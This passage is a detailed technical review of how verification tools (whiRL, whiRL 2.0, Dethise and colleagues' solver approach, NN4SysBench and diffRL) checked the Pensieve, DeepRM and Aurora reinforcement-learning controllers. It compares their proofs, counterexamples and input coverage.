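This suggests another reason for the low quality. Requesting low-quality chunks at the start of a long video can help, because they fill the buffer and allow higher quality later. Mao and colleagues show Pensieve doing this on a slow mobile connection, with the reward that favours high definition. It requested chunks at 300 kbps until the buffer was large enough, then jumped to 1,850 kbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. A 12-second video is too short to benefit from this. The number of remaining chunks is among the inputs, so the network could in principle take the video's length into account.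 But in training the video always started with the same number of chunks remaining, so the network had no examples from which to learn that a short video calls for a different start.

This explanation is a guess, but whiRL could test it by running the same query with 47 remaining chunks, to check whether Pensieve can also start its training video with eight chunks at the lowest quality on a fast connection. If it can, the mistake comes from how Pensieve usually starts a video, and if not, the small number of remaining chunks triggers it.

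Either way, the fault matters for anyone who would use this network to stream advertisements or short clips, since their players would start with inputs like these. It is little evidence of how the network would handle films. A service could avoid the problem without retraining the network by adding a rule that overrides it for short videos. Eliyahu and colleagues mention manual overrides as one use for counterexamples.

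Both requirements concern extreme situations, where the right choice is supposed to be obvious. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that such requirements leave out much of what people want from a controller. It is hard to label a bitrate as wrong under ordinary conditions, so hand-written requirements tend to cover extreme cases. They cite an earlier finding that Pensieve systematically avoided two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps, and that bringing them back improved its performance. Neither whiRL requirement could have revealed this, because a network that never uses a middle bitrate can still pass both.

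### The proof for slow connections

whiRL had found no violation on slow connections, but only for videos of up to 36 seconds. Amir and colleagues wanted a proof without that limit. They report that whiRL 2.0 proved the requirement by k-induction with k = 1, in about 20 minutes, under "certain, realistic, assumptions". In the main text, these are that chunks last 4 seconds and take between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

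The formal definition in the appendix is much more restrictive:

- The last eight chunks all took equally long to download. The time goes from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 111 values.
- The buffer holds exactly 4 seconds.
- The last chunk came at 750 kbps, the second-lowest bitrate.
- The sizes of the next chunk at the six bitrates are fixed.
- The number of remaining chunks can take any value in its range.
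- The network passes if any other bitrate has a higher probability than the top one, 4,300 kbps.

Under the last condition in the appendix, only the top bitrate counts as too high on a slow connection, whereas for whiRL every bitrate above the lowest did. But according to the main text, Pensieve should *decrease* the resolution, which from 750 kbps means dropping to 300. A network that went up to 2,850 kbps instead would still satisfy the formal definition. On a 0.2 Mbps connection, a chunk at that bitrate takes 57 seconds to download, and the video freezes for 53 of them.

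Relaxing the requirement makes some sense at the fast end of the range. If chunks at 750 kbps take exactly 4 seconds to download, the player can continue at that bitrate without freezing, and dropping to 300 kbps would only make the picture worse. This reasoning does not apply at 15 seconds per chunk. Amir and colleagues do not explain why they excluded only the top bitrate.

The two slow-connection checks compare as follows:

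| | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | All those in a video of 3 to 9 chunks | One |
| Last bitrate | 750 kbps at first, then the network's own choice | 750 kbps |
| Download times | More than 4 s | Eight equal times, from a list of 111 |
| Chunks remaining | At most 8 | Any number |
| Violation | Above the lowest bitrate at every decision | The top bitrate, once |
| Result | None found for k from 2 to 8 | Proved impossible |

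Neither result implies the other. whiRL's check requires at least one choice of the lowest bitrate, but it covers only short videos. The whiRL 2.0 proof covers videos of any length that fits the input range, but it allows five of the six bitrates.

So whiRL 2.0 proved that Pensieve's most probable next choice is not 4,300 kbps when the last eight chunks each took the same time, that time is on the list, the buffer holds one chunk and the last bitrate was 750 kbps. This holds however much of the video remains.

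With k = 1, the query contains one decision and no transitions, like the queries of 2019. A proof of such a query can cover runs of any length only if its conditions describe every state that the run can reach, and these conditions do not. Once the network correctly picks 300 kbps, the "last bitrate" input changes to 300, and the proof does not cover the next decision. It also does not cover the first seven decisions in any video, because the history still contains zeros.

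The appendix defines each past throughput as "resolution" divided by download time, without specifying which resolution. The natural reading is that all eight chunks were downloaded at 750 kbps, like the last one. Each chunk would then be 3 megabits, and the 111 download times would correspond to connections between 0.75 and 0.2 Mbps. On this reading, only the number of remaining chunks can vary within a query, which leaves very little for a solver to do.

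In a real player, this number of chunks is always whole. It has at most 48 possible values for the 48-chunk training video, so running the network 5,328 times would answer the question for every download time on the list. The network is small enough for a computer to do this very quickly. The only extra inputs the solver covers are fractional numbers of chunks, which never occur.

Replacing exact values with small ranges would make better use of the solver. Instead of fixing the download time at 4.0 seconds, a query could let each of the eight times vary between 4.0 and 4.1 seconds, and each throughput between 0.73 and 0.75 Mbps. These are simple ranges, so the query doesn't need the product of download time and throughput. Covering download times up to 15 seconds would take 110 queries. If all of them returned UNSAT, the proof would cover every download time from 4 to 15 seconds, including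 cases where the eight times differ slightly within the same tenth of a second. The queries would take longer because 16 more numbers could vary, and some might return spurious counterexamples, in which the throughputs don't quite match the download times. Connections whose speed varies more, as most slow ones do, would still need wider ranges.

In 2026, Zangooei and colleagues described the weaker form of whiRL's slow-connection check, which requires that Pensieve not choose 4.3 Mbps when the buffer holds little video and throughput is at a level the user specifies. Their description matches the whiRL 2.0 appendix better than the original whiRL requirement. No one has yet proved that Pensieve would choose the lowest bitrate even once during a full-length video on a slow connection.

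## DeepRM: scheduling jobs when the cluster is full

whiRL 2.0's proof for Pensieve covered less than its description suggested. For DeepRM, the same tool produced a result that is broader than the requirements it started from. Amir and colleagues proved that when five identical jobs fill the queue, the network always ranks starting job 2 above waiting, however busy the cluster is. This explains why the network picks a job even when the cluster has no room for one. A scheduler that never waits sounds broken, but in DeepRM's own simulator it is hard to find a situation within the scope of the proof where this does any harm.

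### The same four situations, on a new network

Eliyahu and colleagues reused the 10-unit cluster from the 2019 checks, with the same small jobs (one unit of each resource for one timestep) and large jobs (the whole cluster for 20 timesteps). They trained a variant with DeepRM's default settings instead of testing the released network. Amir and colleagues, who say they used the same setup, report a queue with five slots, whereas the original design has ten. The network therefore has six possible outputs, one for each slot and one for waiting.

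whiRL's four requirements are all safety properties, each defined by a bad state:

1. Half of each resource is in use, five small jobs are waiting, and the network waits.
2. The cluster is idle, one large job is waiting, and the network waits.
3. The cluster is full, five small jobs are waiting, and the network does anything except wait.
4. The cluster is full, five large jobs are waiting, and the network does anything except wait.

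Kazak and colleagues posed these situations in 2019. Each concerns a single decision, and whiRL settled each one at k = 1 within seconds.

Eliyahu and colleagues report counterexamples to properties 2, 3 and 4 and a proof of property 1. But they then explain that the proof shows the network will schedule a single large job on an idle cluster, which is property 2. Either the property number or the explanation must be a mistake, and the verdicts on properties 1 and 2 depend on which.

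| Situation | Right decision | Verily, 2019 | whiRL, if the numbers are right | whiRL, if the explanation is right | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in use, five small jobs | Start one | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Idle, five small jobs | Start one | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Holds |
| Idle, one large job | Start it | Holds | Fails | Holds | Not checked |
| Full, five small jobs | Wait | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails on every input |
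| Full, five large jobs | Wait | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails on every input |

All three tools give the same results when the cluster is full. The conflicts concern cases where there is room for a job. whiRL repeated all four verdicts from 2019 if the explanation is right, but reversed two of them if the numbers are right.

Separate training could easily explain a reversal. Kazak and colleagues checked the network that DeepRM's designers had released. Neither kind of job resembles those in the training workload, so two training runs might well lead to different choices. The situations may also differ slightly. If the released network has ten slots, five small jobs fill only half of its queue but all of the later network's. The same explanation works for the half-used cluster, where the 2019 check found a failure and whiRL 2.0's proof implies success.

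The whiRL 2.0 paper gives some support to the numbers. Amir and colleagues, two of whom also worked on whiRL, write that whiRL proved property 1, which they describe as a property about small jobs. If they used whiRL's network, property 1 must hold, because their own proof covers it. However, their summary of whiRL is also inaccurate. It lists three properties instead of four, leaves out the single large job, and describes property 1 with an idle cluster instead of a half-used one.

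Running whiRL's network once, without a solver, would probably settle the matter. On an idle cluster, every cell of the two cluster grids should be 0. One large job in a known slot and an empty backlog fix all the other input values, so property 2 would cover exactly one input to the network.

A failure of property 2 could also last much longer than one timestep. If the network waits, the empty grids stay empty and the job stays in its slot, so the next input is the same as the last. A deterministic network will therefore keep waiting, with the cluster idle, until another job arrives. After 20 timesteps, the job's best possible slowdown is 2 instead of 1. The original DeepRM, which can draw its actions at random, would probably start the job eventually.

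A proof of property 2 would show less than Eliyahu and colleagues say, because their bad state includes only the output "wait". With one job in the queue, four of the five slots are empty, and a network that picked an empty slot would satisfy the property without starting the job. DeepRM's simulator presumably treats that choice as invalid and lets time pass, which would lead to the same endless delay. To rule this out, the bad state should include every output except the slot that holds the job.

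### One comparison that explains the failures

whiRL's queries each fixed how much of the cluster was in use. Amir and colleagues used input abstraction to remove that condition, which frees all 400 inputs in the cluster grids. They filled the queue with five small jobs or five large ones. The unwanted output was that waiting scored at least as high as starting job 2.

The solver found no such input for either queue. It finished in a few seconds, which is plausible for a network with only 20 hidden neurons.

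The proof also covers every choice of colours for the running jobs, so with these two queues, no colouring can make waiting this network's top choice. In the network checked in 2019, the choice of colours could trigger bad decisions.

The proof has different consequences for each of the earlier situations:

- **Room for a small job, five small jobs waiting.** Waiting never has the highest score, and every other output is one of the five jobs. The network therefore starts a small job, whether the cluster is idle or half in use.
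- **Full cluster, five small jobs waiting.** The requirement is that waiting has the highest score. Job 2 always scores higher, so the network makes the wrong choice on every input of this kind.
- **Full cluster, five large jobs waiting.** The requirement fails on every input for the same reason.
- **Idle cluster, one large job waiting.** Nothing follows. The proof requires a full queue, and here at least four slots are empty.

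A counterexample from whiRL shows that the network makes a mistake at least once, but not whether the mistake is rare. whiRL 2.0 shows that, when the cluster is full, the network makes the wrong choice on every input that fits the description. Amir and colleagues conclude that the earlier counterexamples are "not outliers, but rather the general case". They also report proving the opposites of the two failed requirements, meaning that the network never waits on a full cluster with these queues, which already follows from the comparison with job 2.

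They also say that the three requirements do not depend on how much of the cluster is in use. This is true of the verdicts, but the network may still react to cluster use. Suppose that job 2's lead over waiting is 3 − 2 × ReLU(u − 0.4), where u is the fraction of the cluster in use. (This formula is invented, and the real one has hundreds of inputs.) The lead shrinks from 3 on an idle cluster to 1.8 on a full one, so the network reacts to cluster use but never chooses to wait.

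Amir and colleagues describe the policy as biased towards job 2, but their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that job 2 always scores higher than waiting. Job 1 or job 5 might score higher still. To show that the network always picks job 2, they would also have to compare it with each of the other four jobs, and they report no such comparison. Because the five jobs are identical, a preference for one slot would not matter much for a single decision, but it could matter over time. If new jobs from the backlog kept refilling slot 2, the job in slot 1 might wait for as long as this continued. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues gave this kind of starvation as an example of a liveness property, but neither they nor the two later teams checked it for DeepRM.

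The result is also weaker for a scheduler that samples its actions. If job 2 is always more probable than waiting, the probability of waiting is below one half, but it could still be 45%, and the scheduler would then wait often.

The main limit of the proof is that it covers only two kinds of queue. The main text has "identical jobs", but the formal definition restricts these to small or large ones. The proof doesn't cover five medium jobs, four small jobs, or a mixture. It also doesn't state what the solver assumed about the backlog, though the queries are in the published code for the whiRL 2.0 verification tool.

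Identical jobs of other sizes would be easy to add. A job can need 1 to 10 units of each resource and last 1 to 20 timesteps, which gives 2,000 combinations of whole numbers. At five seconds per query, checking all of them would take less than three hours. They would include the jobs in DeepRM's training workload, so the results would also show whether the bias exists under conditions the network was trained for.

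### What the simulator does with a job that does not fit

When the cluster is full, the network picks a job that cannot start immediately, and the software that receives the choice determines what happens next. In Mao and colleagues' simulator, the job gets a reservation if it fits somewhere in the next 20 timesteps. Otherwise, picking it has the same effect as waiting.

The effect of never waiting can therefore be worked out for every situation that the proof covers:

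| Queue | Cluster | What the simulator does | Compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small jobs | Room now | Starts the job | Better |
| Five small jobs | Full now, room later | Reserves the first free timestep | At least about as good |
| Five small jobs | Full for all 20 timesteps | Lets time pass | The same |
| Five large jobs | Idle | Starts the job | Better |
| Five large jobs | Any of it in use | Lets time pass | The same |

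The reservation in the second row fixes the small job's place early, though keeping that place open might sometimes be better. This is rare because the job occupies only a tenth of the cluster for one timestep, the shortest length a job can have, and delaying it loses a full point per timestep.

DeepRM should start a job when the cluster is idle and large jobs fill all five slots, though this case is less obvious. DeepRM is known for holding long jobs back to leave room for short ones, but that strategy cannot work here. A short job that arrives now goes into the backlog, and the network cannot start it until one of the large jobs starts and frees a slot, so delaying the large jobs gains nothing.

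A large job needs all of the cluster's capacity for 20 timesteps, which is the entire grid, so choosing one is invalid if even one small job is running.

In the situations the proof covers, the network loses little or no reward in the simulator by not waiting. A policy can behave this way and still earn the best possible reward there, although Amir and colleagues attribute the behavior to a suboptimal policy.

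Another scheduler might reject a job that doesn't fit and immediately query the network again. The input would not have changed, so a deterministic network would pick the same job. The scheduler would repeat this, doing no useful work, until a running job ended or a new one arrived. A scheduler that started the job anyway would do more harm. One small job would raise memory demand to 11 units on a cluster with 10, and one large job would raise it to 20, so running jobs could slow down or crash.

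So even if the network violates the requirement "wait when the cluster is full" on every possible input, the violation may be harmless, or it may bring down the cluster. The neural network and the solver's answer are the same in both cases. To tell which case applies, someone has to check what the surrounding software does with the action.

Eliyahu and colleagues suggest a way to include that software in the check. If the designers write down their rules for overriding the network, whiRL could add them to the transition relation, and users could then check requirements on the whole system. For DeepRM, the rule could be that choosing a job that doesn't fit counts as waiting, and the requirement could be that the scheduler never puts more work on the cluster than it can hold. In the simulator, any network would meet this requirement, even an untrained one, because the rule alone guarantees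 it.

The published transition relation for DeepRM has no rule for a job that the network picks but the cluster cannot take. If the network schedules a job, the job leaves the queue and takes up resources. If the network waits, the queue stays the same and the cluster use is updated. This omission did not affect the results, because a query with k = 1 contains no transitions. In a longer query about a full cluster, however, the solver would either apply the rule for scheduled jobs and add work to a cluster with no room for it, or find no next state. In the second case, it could return UNSAT for runs that the simulator allows.

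The bias could do real damage when the queue mixes large and small jobs, a case none of the checks included. Suppose one job is using half the cluster for ten more timesteps, a large job is in slot 2, and small jobs are in the other four slots. All four small jobs could start at once. If the bias toward slot 2 extends to this queue, the network picks the large job, which does not fit, and the simulator lets a timestep pass without starting anything. Each small job loses one point per timestep this way, so if the network kept choosing slot 2 for all ten timesteps, the four jobs would lose 40 points in total. The large job would then start and block them for another 20 timesteps.

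Extending whiRL's property 1 to this queue would not catch the mistake, because the property only counts a state as bad if the network outputs "wait", and here the network picks a job. It would be more useful to require the network to pick a job that fits whenever at least one waiting job does. With the half-used cluster and the mixed queue above, the network would violate this requirement if it gave its highest score to waiting or to slot 2. Marabou could check this with one query for each of the two outputs, and the answers would probably take seconds because the network is so small.

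## Checking wider ranges of inputs with several solvers, 2021 to 2026

Verily, whiRL and whiRL 2.0 came from overlapping teams, and all three relied on Marabou. In 2021 a separate team, Dethise and colleagues, checked Pensieve with a different kind of solver. They examined how much an attacker would have to distort the inputs to change a decision, which inputs the network did not need, and whether it ever ranks a bitrate of 1,200 kbps highest. In 2026 Zangooei and colleagues built diffRL, a tool that compares pairs of decisions over much larger parts of the input range and uses several solvers. It found faults in Pensieve and Aurora that the earlier checks could not have found, but it would have missed some faults that whiRL found.

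### Pensieve as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU this way, let a be the weighted sum that enters it and y its output. The encoding adds a variable s and a switch z, which is 0 or 1:

- a = y − s, where y and s are at least 0;
- if z = 1, then s = 0, so y = a (the active case);
- if z = 0, then y = 0 (the inactive case).

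The solver, a commercial program called CPLEX, searches over the settings of the switches, much as Marabou splits on active and inactive neurons. Switches can also restrict the inputs. Pensieve's last bitrate can have only six values, and a few switches stop the solver from returning a counterexample with a bitrate between two of them.

Dethise and colleagues used the network that Pensieve's designers had released and examined it around two states. In the steady case, which they made up, throughput is constant and the buffer has its average level. The uncertain case comes from real test data, and in it the network gives high probability to more than one bitrate. They then searched for the smallest distortion that changes the network's top choice, as a fraction of each input's full range:

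| Inputs the attacker can alter | Steady case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| All throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| All throughputs | 0.288 | 0.085 |
| Latest throughput and download time | 0.342 | 0.104 |
| Buffer | 0.335 | 0.140 |

In the steady case, an attacker cannot change the decision by shifting each input by less than about 8% of its range. Real attackers probably need larger shifts than the solver does, because the solver can change throughputs and download times independently, while slowing a connection changes both together. The guarantee covers only the two chosen states, though, and the result for the uncertain state shows how much the bound depends on which state is chosen.

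They also let some inputs take any valid value while the others stayed fixed. Wrong throughputs or a wrong last bitrate could change the decision in both states. Pensieve's designers had included the sizes of the next chunk's six versions so that the network could use them, but in these two states no valid sizes could change the decision, even if the 750 kbps version was as large as the 4,300 kbps one.

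Two maps of the network's decisions, drawn from the solver's output, help explain whiRL's finding that Pensieve streams short videos at the lowest quality. With 6 seconds in the buffer and throughput below 1,250 kbps, the network always picks 300 kbps if the other inputs have average values. At 1,200 kbps, a chunk at 750 kbps would take 2.5 seconds to download, so the buffer would still grow. Dethise and colleagues see the choice of 300 kbps as sensible caution that fills the buffer. This choice supports the idea that Pensieve habitually starts with low quality to build up a reserve.

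### A bitrate that never comes first

The earlier finding that Pensieve avoids 1,200 kbps came only from watching it on a limited set of recordings. Dethise and colleagues used the solver to search for any input that makes 1,200 kbps the most probable choice under conditions ideal for that bitrate, with throughput constant at 1,200 kbps, the last chunk at the same bitrate, and a moderately full buffer, and found that none exists. They then removed as many conditions as they could, and the proof still worked with only the last four throughputs fixed at 1,200 kbps and every other input unbounded.

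This is one of the broadest proofs about any of the three controllers, since 21 of the 25 inputs are free. The paper's introduction makes the broader claim that no input makes 1,200 kbps the most probable choice, but the proof doesn't cover, for example, a connection that has been running at 1,500 kbps. A player that draws its bitrate at random from the network's probabilities will still sometimes pick 1,200 kbps.

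Dethise and colleagues tried the same method on RL-Cache, which decides what a content delivery network should store. RL-Cache's neurons use a smooth function with an exponential part, so the researchers replaced it with a shifted ReLU. They found the difference negligible in practice, but a proof about the altered network doesn't strictly apply to the original.

### Aurora and Pensieve as benchmarks

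Solvers were difficult to compare because each team chose its own networks and requirements. In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) assembled a common set of test problems from six learned computer systems, including Aurora and Pensieve. The scheduler in the set is Decima, a later system than DeepRM. The researchers retrained every network and warned that a violation in their version does not imply one in the original.

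Some of the requirements concern a single decision, such as not picking the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast. For monotonicity, which here means that better conditions should never lead to a lower rate or quality, they placed two copies of the network side by side and subtracted one output from the other. For Aurora, they also chained copies together to check that the sender speeds up after several steps of good conditions. They generated ten cases from each template and gave each solver 180 seconds per case. The NN4SysBench website lists the results:

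| Requirement | Aurora, original size | Aurora, larger network | Pensieve, each of three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible single decisions | 10 cases hold, 20 fail | 6 hold, 24 fail | All 20 hold |
| Monotonicity | All 10 fail | All 10 fail | All 10 hold |
| Speeding up after several good steps | All 10 hold | All 10 fail | Not tested |

The last row may help explain why whiRL and whiRL 2.0 reached conflicting results on whether Aurora eventually speeds up on a free link. In this benchmark, one team trained two Aurora networks, and the results for the two were opposite in every case on a similar question. This makes it more plausible that the two whiRL teams checked different networks, although the two networks in the benchmark also differ in size.

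The absence of faults in these Pensieve results doesn't contradict the faults found in 2019 and 2021. These are different trained networks, the cases cover different input ranges, and no case covers a whole video. Lin and colleagues describe many of their requirements as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey".

The benchmark also shows that the tools had improved, since its Aurora networks keep the original hyperbolic tangent neurons, whereas earlier teams had to retrain the networks with ReLUs. Marabou settled each Aurora case it could handle in under a quarter of a second on average. The other solver, αβ-CROWN, took two to four seconds despite using a graphics processor, and much of that was probably start-up time. But αβ-CROWN could handle the chained Aurora networks and all the Pensieve networks, while Marabou could handle only the single-decision requirements of the smallest Pensieve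 network.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers also uses problems from this collection. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many that only one or two tools finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists one instance that three tools proved, in 45, 88 and 291 seconds, and a neighbouring one that only two of them proved. The lists identify the instances only by number, and the collection also contains database networks, so these times are weak evidence about Aurora or Pensieve in particular.

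### Comparing two runs of one policy

Most of the requirements in the earlier checks specify a right or wrong action, so they apply only in extreme situations. With 15 seconds of video in the buffer and a 2 Mbps connection, no one can be certain which bitrate is right, but people can agree that a slightly faster connection is no reason to lower the quality sharply.

diffRL checks requirements of this second kind, which Zangooei and colleagues call symbolic properties. Let π(x) be the action that the policy takes on input x, and let s be a small change to the input. The general form is:

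for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here X is the range of inputs to cover, lᵢ and uᵢ limit how much input i can change, f measures how the two actions differ, and d is the tolerance. Two choices of f and the limits give the properties that diffRL was used for:

- **Robustness.** Every input can change by up to ε in either direction, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. A small disturbance must not change the action by much.
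- **Monotonicity.** Only one chosen input can change, and it can only rise, by at most ε. With f(y, z) = y − z, the action must not fall by much when that input rises.

(The paper prints z − y in its general definition of an increasing policy, which would limit how much the action *rises*. Its Aurora properties use the order given here.)

To check such a property, diffRL makes two copies of the network, feeds x to one and x + s to the other, and lets the solver choose both x and s. Pensieve's action is the bitrate with the highest score, so a single query would require the solver to consider every combination of the two copies' actions. diffRL instead runs a separate query for each pair of actions that would violate the property. Each query fixes both actions, which reduces the condition on each copy to five linear inequalities, one for each lower-scoring bitrate. The property holds if every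 query returns UNSAT and fails if any returns SAT.

### Six forbidden pairs

Number Pensieve's bitrates from 0 to 5, which correspond to 240p, 360p, 480p, 720p, 1080p and 1440p. Zangooei and colleagues set the tolerance at d = 3. For a monotonicity property, they list these forbidden pairs, with the choice on the original input first and the choice after the change second:

| Drop | Forbidden pairs |
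|---|---|
| 3 levels | 720p → 240p, 1080p → 360p, 1440p → 480p |
| 4 levels | 1080p → 240p, 1440p → 360p |
| 5 levels | 1440p → 240p |

With n actions, n − m pairs are exactly m levels apart. The number of possible drops of at least d levels is therefore (n − d) + (n − d − 1) + … + 1 = (n − d)(n − d + 1)/2, which is 3 × 4/2 = 6 for Pensieve. Robustness forbids jumps in both directions, so checking it takes 12 queries.

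The list does not quite match the general formula, which allows f to equal d. Under the formula, a drop of exactly three levels should pass, and only the three pairs in the lower two rows should count. In practice, diffRL forbids drops of three or more.

This test is lenient, because with ε = 0.01 the network can drop from 1440p to 720p after a tiny *increase* in throughput and still pass. Without any tolerance, proofs for small increases would add up to a proof for large ones, but with the tolerance they don't. Suppose that throughput rises by 0.01 twice, and that the network drops from 1440p to 720p the first time and from 720p to 360p the second. Each drop is only two levels, so neither violates the property, but together they take the viewer from the best quality to nearly the worst after a total increase of 0.02.

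Zangooei and colleagues define two monotonicity properties for Pensieve. "Capacity utilization" concerns throughput, and "rebuffering avoidance" requires that a fuller buffer not lead to much lower quality. Both use the same ε and d as the robustness property, so any violation of either also violates robustness, and the three properties are not independent tests.

### Three kinds of solver

Zangooei and colleagues used three solvers. Marabou splits the problem into cases for individual neurons, as before. Gurobi, like CPLEX, solves mixed-integer programs. αβ-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition from 2021 to 2023, first calculates how large and how small each neuron's value can get. If the resulting bounds on the output don't settle whether the property holds, it splits the problem into smaller parts and recalculates the bounds.

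The toy network from whiRL shows the principle. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, then h₁ is at most 4 and h₂ at most 8. So h₃ is at most 9, and since h₄ is never negative, the output h₃ − 2h₄ is also at most 9. This proves that the output stays below 10 without splitting the problem into cases. It doesn't prove that the output stays below 5, although the true maximum is 4. Splitting the range of x₁ at zero helps. For x₁ ≥ 0, h₂ is at most 3, so the output is at most 4, which proves the property for that half. The other half needs further splits. αβ-CROWN calculates tighter bounds than these, but it also has to split when its bounds are too loose to prove a property. For diffRL's queries, splitting the ranges of the inputs worked better than splitting on neurons.

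No solver was best in every case. Zangooei and colleagues also studied CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. For its smaller networks, only Gurobi settled every query. For one of the larger networks, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi, and for another, αβ-CROWN settled every query. Zangooei and colleagues also report that αβ-CROWN found fewer violations than Marabou. If that includes the network on which αβ-CROWN settled every query, the two solvers' results conflict, because a correct solver that settles every query must find every violation. The remark may refer only to the other networks.

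Such a policy's output can change abruptly. In one CMARS counterexample on a lightly loaded network, a change of 0.001 in the inputs raised the allocation from 3 blocks of radio capacity to 29.

### Pensieve: a smaller network is easier to check

One of the two Pensieve networks in this study has layers of 128 neurons, and the other has layers of 64. Their rewards were almost the same throughout training, much as Mao and colleagues found in 2017. Both networks are simpler than the original in that they have no convolution filters. But each copy of the larger network has 896 ReLUs, so a query with two copies has 1,792.

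Zangooei and colleagues varied how much of each input's range the queries covered, from 60% to 100%, and stopped each solver after 600 seconds. The solvers settled most queries at 60% to 80% coverage but left many more unsettled at 100%, especially for robustness. They left about 45% fewer capacity-utilization queries unsettled for the smaller network than for the larger one.

They also checked networks saved at intervals during training. Early versions of the larger network often violated the capacity utilization requirement, and the share of queries proved safe grew as training continued. But a few violations remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe later became unsafe again. A proof applies to only one set of weights, and further training can make the network violate a requirement it had met, even while the reward keeps rising. In whiRL's experiments with Aurora and Pensieve,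 however, the requirements that the final network met had held since very early in training.

The Pensieve checks used only Gurobi and αβ-CROWN. In about 60% of the settled queries for the larger network and about 35% for the smaller one, one solver succeeded while the other ran out of time. Using only one solver would therefore have left many more queries open. These shares depend on the time limit and the hardware. Zangooei and colleagues list only an ordinary processor, whereas Lin and colleagues had run αβ-CROWN on a graphics processor.

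The coverage percentages apply to each input separately, so a query covers a much smaller share of all input combinations. At 60%, it leaves out the lowest and highest fifth of every range. Zangooei and colleagues assume that all six bitrates are always available, which presumably leaves 19 inputs free to vary. If so, 60% coverage of each input includes 0.6¹⁹, or about 0.006%, of all combinations, and 80% coverage includes about 1.4%.

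The trimming matters mainly because it removes the extremes. The small percentages alone are no great concern, since many of the missing combinations could never occur in a real player. Rebuffering avoidance is meant for nearly empty buffers, but at 60% coverage the queries skip the emptiest fifth of the buffer's range. For a 48-chunk video they also skip the last nine chunks, which rules out all the short videos in which whiRL found Pensieve stuck at the lowest quality. The hard queries at 100% coverage do include these situations.

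Those queries also include impossible situations, because capacity utilization raises a past throughput without changing the download time that goes with it. whiRL had avoided such mismatches by fixing one of the two values, which made its queries much narrower. As with any over-approximation, diffRL's proofs remain valid, but the violations it finds may be spurious. Zangooei and colleagues describe several counterexamples for CMARS in detail but none for Pensieve, so it is hard to tell how many of Pensieve's violations a viewer could experience.

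### Why Marabou could not read this Pensieve

These results do not include Marabou because it does not support "slicing", which Pensieve's network uses in its first layer to split the list of 25 input numbers into six pieces and process each separately. However, whiRL had checked Pensieve with Marabou in 2021.

Eliyahu and colleagues write only that they supplied the network as a TensorFlow file, a different format from the one later benchmarks used, and do not mention slicing. The obstacle probably lies in how Marabou reads a network file, not in the mathematics. Slicing out inputs 2 to 9 and multiplying them by weights gives the same result as multiplying all 25 inputs by a larger table of weights that has zeros for the other 17. For the 128-neuron network, that table would have 25 × 768 = 19,200 entries, of which only 3,200 are not zero. After this rewriting, the first layer is an ordinary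 one that Marabou can handle.

NN4SysBench similarly made a separate version of Pensieve for Marabou that uses a "split" operation instead of slicing. Marabou then checked the smallest network's single-decision requirements in about two seconds each. So diffRL could probably have used Marabou for Pensieve too, and Marabou might have settled some of the queries that the other two solvers could not.

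### Aurora: safe in the middle of the range, unsafe at full range

The Aurora network in this study receives statistics for three past intervals instead of ten, for a total of nine inputs. It is much larger than the original, with layers of 128 neurons. It replaces the sending ratio with its inverse, the share of packets the receiver acknowledged, so 1 still means no loss and lower values mean more loss.

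Aurora outputs a number rather than choosing from a list, so no splitting into pairs is needed. Zangooei and colleagues treat the output as the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, from which the sender draws its action. A violation occurs if the mean is at least 0.25 on the original input and at most −0.25 after the change. At those limits, each draw has a 69% chance of having the same sign as its mean. The sender would therefore have a 0.69², or 48%, chance of speeding up on the original input and slowing down on the changed one (the paper says about 40%).

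They checked three properties, all with ε = 0.01:

- A higher share of acknowledged packets should not turn an increase into a decrease.
- A lower latency ratio should not do so either.
- Small changes to any of the inputs should not reverse the direction, either way.

With 70% of each input's range, all three solvers proved all three properties. With the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of each property, while Marabou and αβ-CROWN ran out of time.

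As with Pensieve, the proofs cover less of the input space than the 70% figure suggests. With nine inputs, they cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the combinations. Cutting 15% from both ends of each range presumably also excludes the best network conditions, because a link without loss has the highest possible share of acknowledged packets and a link without queueing has the lowest possible latency ratio. The proofs would then exclude the excellent link on which whiRL found Aurora slowing down, and only the full-range queries, where violations exist, would include it.

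A single wrong decision hardly matters, because a mean of 0.25 raises the sending rate by about 0.6% and a mean of −0.25 lowers it by the same factor. The violations look more serious when the output is compared with the inputs. The output has to change by at least 0.5 while no input changes by more than 0.01, so the policy is extremely steep at that point. Jay and colleagues had measured noise of about 3% of the delay on their standard test link, which even a proof of robustness for ε = 0.01 would not cover.

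These results also make the loop whiRL found on a free link a little more plausible, because they show that tiny variations in the readings can make another Aurora network reverse direction. Zangooei and colleagues do not report where in the input range this happens, so the conditions may be quite different from those in whiRL's loop.

### Did earlier work check only single points?

Zangooei and colleagues argue that earlier tools, including whiRL and that of Dethise and colleagues, could check only "point properties", in which the input and the reference action are fixed constants. This is wrong about whiRL's work on Aurora, where the requirement about heavy loss lets all 30 inputs vary and sets no upper limit for a third of them. The proof about 1,200 kbps leaves 21 of Pensieve's 25 inputs unbounded, and whiRL 2.0's proof for DeepRM covers every level of cluster use.

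The criticism is fairer for other results. Dethise and colleagues calculated tampering limits that each apply around one chosen state. whiRL 2.0's proof for Pensieve fixes nearly every input except the number of remaining chunks, so it is close to checking a list of points. Elsewhere in their paper, Zangooei and colleagues more accurately describe whiRL's properties as concerning "fixed, extreme input conditions". whiRL's ranges for Aurora contain infinitely many inputs, but they are narrow and lie at the edge of what a sender experiences.

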